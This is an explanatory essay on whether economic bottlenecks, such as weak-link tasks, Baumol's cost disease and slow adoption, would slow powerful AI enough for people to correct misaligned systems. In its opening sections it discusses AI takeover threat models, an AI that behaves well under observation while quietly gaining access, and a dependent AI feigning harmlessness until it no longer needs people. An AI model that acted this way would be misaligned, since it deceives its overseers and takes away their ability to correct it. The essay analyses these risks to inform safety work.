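# Will economic bottlenecks slow powerful AI enough to keep it safe?

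## The argument that a complex economy will slow powerful AI

Powerful AI is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most cognitive work. Some economists expect it to take decades to change the world, because an economy consists of many kinds of work, and the work that AI cannot do will hold back the work that it can. Even if AI could propose a new drug in an afternoon, the drug would still need years of trials and a factory to make it. Some people conclude that slow change would also make AI safer, because society would have time to notice and correct AI systems that misbehave before the harm becomes irreversible.

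The harm they have in mind falls under existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This includes a future in which everyone survives but people have permanently lost any say over it. Much of the worry is about misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. The feared result is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes, whether or not anyone dies. Misalignment is only one source of the risk, because people can also do great damage with an AI system that obeys them perfectly.

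Software often does things its makers did not intend without threatening anybody, so the claim that misaligned AI would take over needs a reason. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives two. ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI ends in human extinction.) The first is competition. A firm or an army that lets AI decide moves faster than one that waits for a person, so people hand over decisions to keep up with their rivals. The second comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that a system with almost any open-ended goal will pursue it better if it keeps running and controls more resources. Bostrom also argued that intelligence does not bring good intentions, since a very capable system could have any goal. People are also bad at writing goals down, because a measure such as GDP stops tracking human welfare once somebody pushes hard enough on it. Growiec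 and Prettner stress that takeover requires neither consciousness nor hostility, since a conflict over energy or computing power would be enough.

The economic argument against this picture relies on the idea of a bottleneck, a step that limits the whole process however much the other steps improve. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), a set of lecture slides by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, gives the example of the machines that the Dutch firm ASML builds for manufacturing computer chips. A chipmaker that cannot get one of these machines gains nothing from better chip designs.

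### The five steps

Laid out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Producing goods and services takes many tasks that cannot easily replace one another. A hospital with superb diagnosis and no nurses cannot care for its patients.
2. So even very capable AI changes the economy slowly. Faster work on some tasks leaves total output waiting for the rest.
3. AI depends on the same economy. People run the mines, chip factories, power stations and repair crews that keep AI systems going, and AI systems will need those people for a long time.
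4. Misaligned AI systems will show themselves during the slow period, through failures that people notice and survive.
5. Society will respond in time, by fixing the systems, restricting them or refusing to use them.

The claims about tasks and growth are most fully developed in a model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, also of Stanford, in which the tasks that machines have not yet taken over act as weak links. The two discussed it in February 2026 in Markus' Academy, a series of online talks, and Princeton published a summary by Pablo Balsinde, a doctoral student, titled *Past Automation and Future AI*. In two sentences, Balsinde goes from the second step of the argument almost to the fifth, writing that the weak links delay explosive growth by 75 years and that humanity therefore "may have time" to solve its problems, including AI's existential risks.

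The wording is the student's, whereas Jones's own slides emphasise that people *should use* the intervening years to prepare. Jones also takes the danger seriously. The slides describe two versions of existential risk, one from bad actors who use AI to cause harm and one from AI as an alien intelligence more powerful than we are. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the danger would be justified in most of the scenarios considered. Jones thinks the change could still be large despite the delay. The journal version of the February argument came out in the summer, and its Chinese translation, *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), says that growth could pass 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. An editor's note in the translation says Jones has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June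 2026 as a paid employee of Anthropic, the AI company.

The economist Noah Smith argues in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (Noahpinion, 2026) that AI depends on people. An AI system that wanted to do without humanity would need to control an entire supply chain, from mining and refining minerals to making chips, building data centres and manufacturing robots. Smith thinks robotics is still rudimentary and that AI will need humans as its agents in the physical world "for years to come". Some economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) made a similar point about growth rather than takeover, naming energy, chip supply and the time it takes to build data centres as limits on how fast GDP could grow.

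Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has long defended the claims that misbehaviour will show and that people will deal with it. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he expected concrete signs of trouble to appear before it was too late. His reasoning depends on progress not being "lumpy", or concentrated in a few large jumps. Most innovation, he says, comes as many small improvements. The best locomotives, for example, improved fairly smoothly from about 1800 onwards, and the most-cited academic papers account for a relatively small share of all citations. If AI develops like that, a harmless system won't become unstoppable in a single day. Hanson agreed that if one system could suddenly improve itself beyond anyone's reach, people would have to do the safety work beforehand.

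Four years later, in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson described the mechanism. He argues that the organisations that make AI systems test and monitor them closely because testing is cheap and they are liable for damage. When a system's values are off, the harm falls mostly on its makers and their customers, so both have a reason to look for faults. Where a failure might hurt outsiders more than makers and customers, Hanson would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance. He concedes that AI systems might "act deceptively when they can get away with it", but replies that people do too, which is why we test for deception and watch more closely when circumstances change.

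Commenters in the LessWrong thread *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand* quote a 2023 post in which Hanson expects the next great economic transition to take roughly a decade, which he calls "plenty of time" for ordinary software testing to notice alignment problems. One commenter objects that the decade is extrapolated from three cases (the rise of humans, farming and industry), and that nobody should trust a fourth value drawn from three points to within a narrow range. That seems right. Hanson also draws the same reassurance from a ten-year transition that Balsinde draws from a 75-year delay. If a decade is enough, the reassurance must come mainly from the testing rather than from the slowness of the economy.

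### Where the economics stops

Economists have evidence on the claims about tasks, growth and supply chains, including income figures going back 150 years and records of how long electricity and computers took to change the economy. They have no comparable record for the claim that a misaligned AI system will reveal itself. That depends on what training does to such systems and on whether anyone can tell a well-meaning system from one that only behaves well during tests. The claim about society's response depends on governments and competing companies. Economics can help assess that claim, as Hanson's use of liability shows, but a growth model can't predict how governments and companies will respond.

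So the speed of economic growth doesn't determine whether AI is safe. Growth could stay at an ordinary 3% while an AI system that performs well under observation gains access, month by month, to things its operators would never knowingly have given it. Or growth could speed up sharply while AI systems turn out to be easy to understand and correct, in which case the speed would do less harm than people fear.

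Slow economic growth does not imply slow progress in AI. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a reasonable baseline. Yet both think the explosion in AI capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening. If they are right on both counts, the time rich-country incomes take to double is a poor guide to how soon an AI system could deceive its operators or break into a bank.

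AI's dependence on people may also make misaligned systems harder to detect. If a system has goals of its own but cannot keep running without human workers, open revolt would be foolish for as long as it needs them. Until then, it also has reason to look harmless. The more effectively this dependence deters revolt, the fewer warning signs there may be. This worry does not apply to crude systems that fail openly, and the argument is strongest for those.

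Bottlenecks also give people a motive to remove them. This motive is central to Growiec and Prettner's argument that commercial pressure would lead to AI takeover. They argue that slow human decision-making would severely limit growth, and that the missed opportunity would tempt somebody to remove the human. Smith expects the same wherever data is plentiful and people can check the results. On this view, firms spend the years of delay working to become less dependent on people, and the protection described in the third step weakens as they succeed.

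Someone who gives each of the argument's five steps an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier steps are true, should give all five together a chance of about 33%. Good evidence for the economic steps cannot make up for weak evidence for the two that follow. The world might still be safe if the argument fails, since alignment might turn out to be easy or powerful AI might arrive much later than its makers expect.

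### Two meanings of a fragile economy

Both the reassured and the worried call the modern economy fragile, and they mean different things by the word.

An economy can be hard to run without people. It depends so heavily on skills nobody has written down, on maintenance and on indirect suppliers that if an AI system seized control, the electricity would soon fail. The third step of the argument relies on fragility in this sense, which limits AI.

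An economy can also be easy to break. If every task is essential, an attacker, whether a person or a machine, needs to ruin only one. In a working paper with the same title as the slides, Jones concludes from this that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks.

Both senses appear in Smith's essay, one reassuring Smith and the other adding to Smith's worries. Smith thinks a robot uprising is a distant prospect because mines and chip factories are hard to run without people. Smith worries more about farm machinery. Nearly every tractor and harvester in rich countries runs on software, AI will soon write that software, and if it stopped working there might be too few human programmers left to repair it before people began to starve. Smith compares this with the just-in-time supply chains that proved brittle in 2020. Smith worries even more about a terrorist using AI to design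 and release engineered viruses, because that attacker would need no robots and would not care whether the power stations ran the following month.

The two senses therefore apply to different dangers. A system that needs the economy has a reason to spare it, and an economy that is hard to run without people protects us from such a system. It doesn't protect us from someone who wants destruction for its own sake, or from a system that can achieve its goal without surviving.

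Smith does not rank the failure of farm software first among these worries, because many companies make AI and another company's system could probably fix what a rogue one had broken. Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* that one AI far ahead of the rest in military and security coding could upset the balance of power, but that the problem shrinks if many firms sell similar abilities. Growiec and Prettner instead assume that one system eventually dominates, because software copies perfectly at almost no cost and a small lead in intelligence could compound as systems improve themselves. Whether rival AI systems can check one another depends on how AI develops, and the structure of the wider economy does not settle it.

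### Economists on both sides

Before the recent growth models, the gradualist case often rested on history alone. The business and innovation writer Amar Bhidé gave a blunt version in *The Boring Truth About AI*, published in Project Syndicate in 2024. Bhidé wrote that experts who warn of catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war "ignore the gradual, diffused nature of technological development". Steam engines, computers, antibiotics and mRNA vaccines all evolved through the efforts of huge numbers of people with no one in command, and Bhidé expected AI to do likewise. Bhidé infers safety from slow development without asking whether AI systems would show their faults, perhaps because earlier technologies such as steam engines could not hide theirs. Bhidé also treats rapid advance in AI as a mania, a view that has become hard to maintain now that economists as sceptical of fast growth as Moll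 and Imas accept the advance in capabilities.

Economists disagree about how much time there is. On 13 July 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham released a short statement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), with more than 200 signatures, 16 of them from Nobel laureates. The signatories say that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could bring a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in a vastly shorter time. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to start building guardrails and institutions now. Within days nearly 2,000 people had signed, including Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*. Cowen signed even though he had argued in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025) that much of the American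 economy would adopt AI slowly.

The signatures are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Axios attributed the broad agreement to the organisers keeping the text tight and vague, and its use of "may" and "could" means that signing it doesn't commit anyone to a forecast. The risk it names is large-scale job displacement, with no mention of extinction or takeover. Still, the text is hard to reconcile with the idea that economists as a group expect plenty of time to adapt. Korinek, who is on leave at Anthropic, said that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt and that AI may give them "only a few years". John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing, and said he was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu of MIT signed for a different reason: he wanted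 to redirect AI research away from replacing workers.

Growiec and Prettner model an AI that performs every economically valuable task better than people, and they assume that a takeover by it would be irreversible. In their model, a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to lower the chance of extinction, and would often prefer not to build such an AI at all if that chance could not be reduced to zero. That preference reverses only if human welfare can keep rising with wealth without limit, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety.

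Growiec and Prettner's model does not refute the five steps, because it assumes away most of the obstacles. In the model, machines can do everything, and energy and other hardware are plentiful enough not to limit growth. Growiec, a self-described "doomer", has complained on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, that fellow economists tacitly assume AI will always remain a tool in people's hands. That is his impression of colleagues, but anyone who does assume it has ruled out AI takeover, however fast the economy moves. Growiec and Prettner find large safety spending worthwhile even when the probability of catastrophe is low, so a reader could think the five-step argument probably correct and still accept their advice.

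## How tasks that AI cannot do limit growth

If some tasks still need people, economists can calculate how much those tasks would hold back the rest. The simplest calculation needs only two numbers: the share of the economy that AI takes over, and how easily people can make do with more of one thing and less of another.

### Weak links

In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in record cold and exploded. Its O-rings, cheap rubber seals between sections of the booster rockets, had become brittle in the cold and leaked, and that failure destroyed the whole shuttle. Partly inspired by the accident, the economist Michael Kremer published the O-ring model in 1993. In the model, making a product takes a series of tasks, and the product's value depends on the chances of each task going right, multiplied together.

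Suppose a process has ten tasks and each independently goes right 90% of the time. All ten go right only about 35% of the time. Perfecting one task raises that to 39%, while perfecting nine raises it to 90%. Improving one task therefore helps most when the others already go well, and a machine that does one task flawlessly adds little to a process that often fails elsewhere.

Jones applies the idea to jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said we should stop training radiologists. Today there are more radiologists, and they earn more, which Jones attributes to their doing more than reading scans. When a machine takes over some of the tasks in a job, the remaining tasks can become more valuable, and so can the person who does them. If the machine can do every task in the job, wages fall, and Jones gives Uber drivers as the example.

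In the 1960s, William Baumol explained why services become more expensive when productivity rises faster in other industries. A string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker makes far more in an hour. Musicians' pay still has to rise, or they would leave for better-paid work, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it affects nursing and teaching too. If people keep buying these services as prices rise, a growing share of spending goes to work that machines have not improved, and the growth of the whole economy slows towards the rate at which that work improves.

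### What one perfect task adds

The strength of the cost disease depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input replaces another. Suppose the price of an input falls by 1% relative to the others. If σ is 2, firms use about 2% more of it relative to the others, and its share of total spending rises. If σ is 0.5, they use only about 0.5% more, and its share falls. When σ is below 1, no amount of one input can make up for having none of another.

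In an economy with two equally weighted tasks and a σ of 0.5, output is Y = 2 / (1/A + 1/B), where A and B are the amounts of the two tasks. If A and B both start at 1, output is 1. Output rises to 1.82 if AI makes the first task ten times as productive, to 1.98 if AI makes it a hundred times as productive, and to 2 if the task becomes infinitely productive. The same formula gives the average speed of a round trip. Someone who drives into town at 30 miles an hour and gets home instantly averages 60, because the outward leg takes as long as before.

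Spending shifts toward the task that nobody improved. Each task starts with half of the spending, but once the first is ten times as productive, it accounts for about 9% and the other task for 91%.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out the general case. Raise output to the power (σ−1)/σ and it becomes a sum with one term for each task. In competitive markets, each term's share of the sum equals that task's cost share, meaning its share of total spending. When σ is below one the power is negative, so a task that becomes infinitely productive contributes zero. If the tasks that AI takes over had a cost share of s, the sum shrinks to 1−s of its old size. Undoing the power gives the new output as a multiple of the old:

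gain = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

With s and σ both at 0.5, the gain is 2, as in the example.

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. If AI made everything that software does infinitely productive, GDP would rise by 2% at a σ of 0.5, and by less than 1% at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. They also consider all cognitive work, the kind a remote worker could do on a computer. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work. They estimate that making all of that work infinitely productive would raise GDP by 18% (their formula gives 19% when rounded to the nearest point), or about eight or nine years of ordinary growth at 2%.

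These results are very sensitive to σ. The table applies the formula to a wider range of cases and gives output after the change as a multiple of output before it.

| Share of spending that AI takes over | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (cognitive labour) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
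| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The blog Conversable Economist (2026), written by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, reports another version of the calculation from Jones's essay in that journal. In this version, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which now makes up half of economic inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. That figure fits a σ of 0.2. AI takes over half the economy instead of a third, but the gain hardly changes because the assumed σ is lower.

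Nobody can observe σ between tasks directly, so Jones and Tonetti start from studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital, such as machines and buildings. The estimates they cite run from about 0.3 to 0.7. They treat these as a ceiling on σ because the studies include the effect of firms automating new tasks when wages rise, which makes replacement look easier. A ceiling of 0.7 allows their choice of 0.3, but it also allows a σ of 0.5, at which perfect cognitive AI adds 50% to GDP.

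Their other evidence is the share of income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%, although a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computers could easily have replaced everything else, their share should have grown as they got cheaper. This is good evidence about computers so far, which have needed people to tell them what to do. As Jones puts it in the essay's summary, people must still decide which matrix to invert. An AI system that also makes that decision could replace people where a computer only helped them.

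The formula also keeps the remaining tasks at their current level, so it leaves out the work that displaced workers could do instead. Suppose half the workforce in the two-task economy does each task. If AI takes over the first task and all its workers move to the second, B doubles and output rises to 4. This omission is large for cognitive labour, though retraining accountants as electricians would take years. Jones and Tonetti's growth model does let workers move.

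### What earlier machines did

To forecast the effects of AI, Jones and Tonetti first estimate how much earlier machines contributed to growth. They study growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth in output left over after subtracting the contributions of extra workers and equipment. It averaged 1.2% a year in US private business between 1950 and 2023.

A firm gains little at first from replacing a worker with a machine, because it switches at about the point when the machine becomes cheaper, and the two then cost about the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves and the worker doesn't. A payroll clerk adds up a column of figures by hand about as fast as one did in 1950, while the computers that took over the job have become far faster.

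Measuring this requires knowing which tasks machines took over and when, so Jones and Tonetti asked Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool, to list at least 100 essential tasks in each sector. The list was limited to tasks that people could in principle do and that the sector already needed in 1950. They also asked what fraction of each task machines were doing at regularly spaced dates, and averaged the answers. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On average, about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did passed to machines each year.

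Jones and Tonetti combine these answers with official data on output and incomes, and find that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. They then estimate what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but the machines already in use had kept improving at the historical pace. At least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared, or 1.0 of the 1.2 percentage points a year. Improvement at a fixed set of tasks runs into the same limit as improvement at the first task in the two-task economy. Almost no income would have gone to capital by 2023, compared with 42% in the real economy.

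The 87% depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true rate of automation was only half of what ChatGPT reported, the machines' lead over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. Their January draft calls the ChatGPT estimate the key "weak link" in their results, and they plan to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary. The lost share also depends on the choice of σ. It is 57% when σ is 0.1 and 134% when σ is 0.5, and a share above 100% would mean that productivity had fallen.

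The estimate has also changed between versions. In January, it was essentially all of productivity growth since 1950. Balsinde reported from the February talk that automation accounted for around half of past growth, and the 87% comes from the March version. Automating new tasks seems to have mattered a great deal, but the exact share seems unreliable.

### From ideas to machines and back again

Economic models of AI and growth usually build on a 2019 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who treat AI as the latest stage in a long process of automation. In their model, difficult tasks can hold growth down even when machines do nearly everything else, but growth can explode if machines come to do every task in both production and research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, stresses that sectors that are hard to improve keep growth bounded. But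 it also cites Tom Davidson and colleagues, who find that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

Aghion, Jones and Jones assume a rate of automation, whereas Jones and Tonetti make it depend on ideas. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the economy spends a fixed fraction of its output on research, which produces ideas that improve machines much faster than they improve people. As machines become cheaper relative to wages, firms give them more tasks, which raises output and therefore research spending. Jones and Tonetti call this cycle a flywheel. It slows because new ideas get harder to find as the stock of them grows, and because the tasks that people still do hold back output and therefore research.

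In the model, a single number, Φ, measures the strength of the loop. If Φ is below one, the loop weakens with each turn and growth settles at a steady rate, but if Φ is above one, the loop strengthens with each turn and growth rises without limit. Φ is roughly the yearly rate at which people improve plus the automation rate divided by (1−σ), all divided by the growth rate of total output. A lower σ makes Φ smaller, and faster automation makes it larger.

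Jones and Tonetti run the model twice. One forecast extends the pattern of private business since 1950. The other assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry between 1987 and 2017.

| | Historical pattern | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people, per year | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
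| Growth at the start of the simulation | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income | 13% above trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

If the historical pattern continues, AI adds 13% to income by 2060 compared with a world in which growth never sped up. The gain is small because growth speeds up slowly. For 75 years, the forecast is also almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or people always keep 3% of them. Balsinde's 75-year delay matches this forecast.

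If all machines improve like computers, growth approaches 10% within the next 14 years, which Moll and Imas call extremely unlikely in that period, and income becomes infinite before 2060. (The equations no longer describe anything real at that point, but growth has become extremely fast by then.) Jones and Tonetti call even this explosion "notably slow", since the simulation starts around 2020 and weak links hold it back for almost 40 years. It is slower than some AI developers forecast, but still fast for a government that needs a decade to write and enforce a new law. The simulation begins with growth of 4.2%, about twice the long-run American average, so it is better read as a thought experiment than as a path from today's economy.

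Even the historical forecast is sensitive to the value of Φ. With Φ at 0.95 and population growing at 1% a year, economic growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, but so slowly that it would still be 2.5% in 2075. With Φ at 0.90 it would settle at 9%, and with Φ at 1 it would rise without limit.

The forecasts have changed along with the estimates behind them. The forecast based on historical patterns is modest in every version. In January it put income 4% above trend in 2040 and 19% above in 2060, and in March the figures were 3% and 13%. In the slides that Jones presented in May, the 2060 figure was 15%. Growth in the computer-like case reached 13% by 2040 in those slides, up from nearly 10% in March.

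### Research aimed at the bottleneck

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) responded to the January draft. Coey thinks the paper will become a standard reference on past automation but doubts that it will change any optimist's mind, because nothing in the model is specific to AI and a growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago.

Coey's best objection is that the model ignores how inventors choose what to work on. The model has a single stock of ideas, and each new idea improves every machine by the same proportion, whereas real inventors look for the most valuable problem. In the two-task economy, once AI has made the first task ten times as productive, a 1% improvement in the slow task raises output by about 0.9%, while the same improvement in the fast task raises it by about 0.09%. The reward for improving the slow task is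 ten times as large, and this ratio grows as the productivity gap widens.

This is a gap in the model. Still, the reward for making nursing or house repair more productive has been large for a century, and progress in both has been slow, so a strong incentive may not be enough. The tasks that remain are presumably ones that people have already tried hard to make more productive. Whether AI will make that easier is disputed, and data from before powerful AI can't settle it. Coey also points out that AI may change how productive research is, which Jones and Tonetti hold constant. Because their model has a single stock of ideas, it can't treat AI research separately from other research, or show AI systems improving AI faster than the wider economy advances.

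Another objection is that people and machines often share a task, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model either a person or a machine does each one. An electrician might photograph a junction box and ask an AI system what is wrong. AI might make bottleneck workers faster in this way long before it replaces them. Jones and Tonetti could split the electrician's job into diagnosing the fault, which the machine does, and pulling the cable, which the person does. Pulling the cable would then be the weak link, though a smaller one than the whole job was.

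Coey would also add digital workers to the model, as labour that grows with investment instead of the birth rate. Coey cites the saying that it takes a model to beat a model, and admits that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them.

### Machines or new workers

People who worry about AI have long complained that economists classify it as capital. Economists have good reasons to treat capital and labour differently. Giving the same workers more equipment has diminishing returns, since a second laptop adds much less than the first. Population growth doesn't have that problem in the same way, because newcomers both produce and buy things, some start companies, and big cities tend to be more productive than small ones. An AI system that can learn any job, manage a project and found a business is more like a newcomer than a laptop, and firms could copy it a billion times.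 Growiec makes a closely related complaint, that economists treat AI as a tool, and would replace the distinction between people and machines with one between physical work and information processing.

There could be demand for what AI systems produce even if they, unlike immigrants, don't spend wages on things like holidays. Rich people already spend billions on rockets. AI systems with money to spend, or owners with projects for them, could likewise buy what they need to develop a cure for cancer or build a quantum computer. Whether people would benefit depends on whose goals the spending serves.

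In the two-task economy, the complaint is that AI will raise A and B together. If both grow by the same factor, output does too, so neither task is a bottleneck, whatever the value of σ.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task, so it makes no difference whether an AI system counts as capital or labour. Once machines can do every task at a competitive cost, output grows with the stock of machines and growth explodes. In their forecasts, the time it takes to automate the last tasks holds growth down.

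Jones and Tonetti base the speed of automation in their model on decades of data about machines, such as combine harvesters and welding robots, that mostly did one job each. The model starts with machines taking over 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year, and the rate rises over time. If it stayed at 1.7%, people would still be doing half of those tasks in 2064. A system that learns the way a new employee does might take over many tasks at once, and the record of earlier machines would not show how fast.

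A purely digital worker can't rewire a house. The cognitive-labour calculation assumes unlimited digital workers and no robots, and the gain was 18% at a σ of 0.3. For AI to act as new labour throughout the economy, it must also be able to do physical work.

### When the robots arrive

After hearing Jones speak, a blogger who writes as Bayesian Investor replied in July 2026 with a forecast of at least 30% annual growth by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor attributes nearly all of the difference to when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person. The blogger expects this around 2030, whereas Jones's slower forecast implies the 2040s or later. Bayesian Investor thinks that with the earlier date, Jones's model should also produce growth of at least 30%.

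Bayesian Investor argues that Jones and Tonetti's data series, which end between 2017 and 2023, stop too early to show much effect from AI systems whose learning carries over from one task to another. Bayesian Investor thinks this kind of general learning broke the old trend about a decade ago but has only lately grown large enough to matter. One piece of evidence is that the length of the tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has been rising fast. Bayesian Investor expects physical work to follow, and thinks that software no longer limits robots much and that the remaining obstacles are mostly ordinary hardware engineering and the cost of training.

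Bayesian Investor is right that the old trend can't rule this out. Jones and Tonetti call their two forecasts extremes, but the computer industry's record from 1987 to 2017 sets no upper limit on how fast a general learner could take over tasks. The prediction for robots has less support than the criticism of the data. METR's measure covers mostly software work, and extending it to kindergartens and building sites needs a further argument. Jones uses self-driving cars as a warning in his slides. Cars drove themselves across a desert for a US military research prize in 2005, and more than 20 years later the technology is still spreading. Regulation and slow adoption caused part of that delay.

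Bayesian Investor's dividing line may not explain disagreement among economists in general either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts disagreed mainly because they held different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because of their beliefs about how fast AI would progress. Even if economists agreed on when robots will arrive, much of their disagreement might therefore remain.

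Bayesian Investor also claims that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This goes too far, because land, energy and minerals can be weak links too, and with a low σ a shortage of electricity limits output just as much as a shortage of nurses. Conversable Economist similarly argues that AI will not make everything free, since it will not create more land or natural resources. But robots can build power stations and cannot make more human workers, so growth could still be far faster if energy is the bottleneck than if people are. Bayesian Investor expects energy limits after 2030 and still forecasts 30% growth.

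### Work that may always need people

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, argues in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) that machines eventually take over every true bottleneck. He assumes that AI can do any human task given enough computing power. A task is a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless either the amount of the task done or the value of doing a little more of it also grows without limit. If only people do such a task while computing power keeps growing, an extra hour of their work becomes more and more valuable, until it is worth more than the computing power needed to replace them, and machines then take over. Wages end up at the cost of the computing power that could do the same work, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Marc Bara's *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) sets out this argument and then amends it.

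If Restrepo's assumption holds, a bottleneck can delay growth but can't stop it for good. His result doesn't establish how long the delay would last, which matters for the safety argument. Robots need far more computing than chatbots because they must see and move in real time. In Bara's example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of cognitive work. With computing power growing at about 22% a year, AI can do the cognitive work after about 12 years and the physical work after about 92. That 80-year gap is partly due to Bara's assumption of slow growth. If computing power doubled every year, the gap would be about 23 years.

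Bara also considers physical tasks that no amount of computing could automate. In that case, people permanently keep a stable share of income. But Bara assumes that such tasks exist and are essential, so the result clarifies the disagreement without settling it.

Jones and Tonetti give five examples of work that people will probably still be doing decades from now: playing professional sport, teaching a kindergarten class, replacing the wiring in a building under renovation, negotiating a tricky business deal, and caring overnight for a confused dementia patient. If people always keep 3% of tasks, growth never explodes. It eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which they put at 0.5% a year, and nearly all income goes to labour.

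Humans may keep doing some of these tasks because machines can't, and others because people won't want machines to. Even if a robot could run a kindergarten, parents might refuse to send their children there. Jones made a similar point about music, art and sport in slides shown in May. Where people prefer humans, cheaper computing won't change much, so Restrepo's argument is weaker.

Bayesian Investor accepts that some areas such as dementia care or sport may resist automation, but thinks they will not be needed for "expanding Elon Musk's empire". This reply matters more for AI risk than for GDP. In the two-task economy, the first task can grow a millionfold while total output never quite doubles. If the first task is making chips, robots and power plants, and the second is looking after small children, GDP could grow modestly while the machines' part of the economy multiplied. To restrain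 AI systems, the shortage would have to be in work that they themselves depend on. Of Jones and Tonetti's five examples, only the rewiring, and perhaps the business deal, is work that a data centre would need.

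## How slowly firms, regulators and workers adopt AI

People still do plenty of work that a machine could do, because nobody has built a usable product, no manager has bought one, or the law reserves the work for a licensed person. Economists call the spread of a technology into use "diffusion". Some of the best-known forecasts of slow change rely more on slow diffusion than on weak links.

### From a capability to everyday use

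Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, divide the spread of a technology into stages in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Someone invents a method, such as the large language model, and a company builds a product with it. People and firms start using the product, and use then grows as habits, workplaces and sometimes laws change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this process to take decades for AI, as it did for electricity and computers, even if the methods improve very quickly.

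A method that works most of the time isn't good enough for a product whose mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more places and collect better data. That took more than two decades, because developers couldn't speed it up by putting thousands of bad cars on the road.

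People can be slow to use even a finished product. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor reported in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using its "thinking" models on any given day, nearly a year after OpenAI released them. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Use jumped when OpenAI released GPT-5, which picked the model for the user. Apparently, people had access to the better models for months but didn't select them from the menu.

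Adopting AI takes an organisation more work than choosing a product. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a rebuttal by the AI Futures Project, which expects very fast progress, describes how a hospital would have bought a prediction tool in the 2010s. The medical director would have sat through long meetings, paid the supplier millions, hired specialists to connect the tool to the hospital's systems and sent the doctors to training.

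The gains from AI may still not come until people reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened the first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned the whole building around the production line, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained people. Much of what a firm knows about its own work is unwritten, so each firm may have to work out its own reorganisation.

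Where mistakes can hurt people, users also have to trust the product. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the disease.

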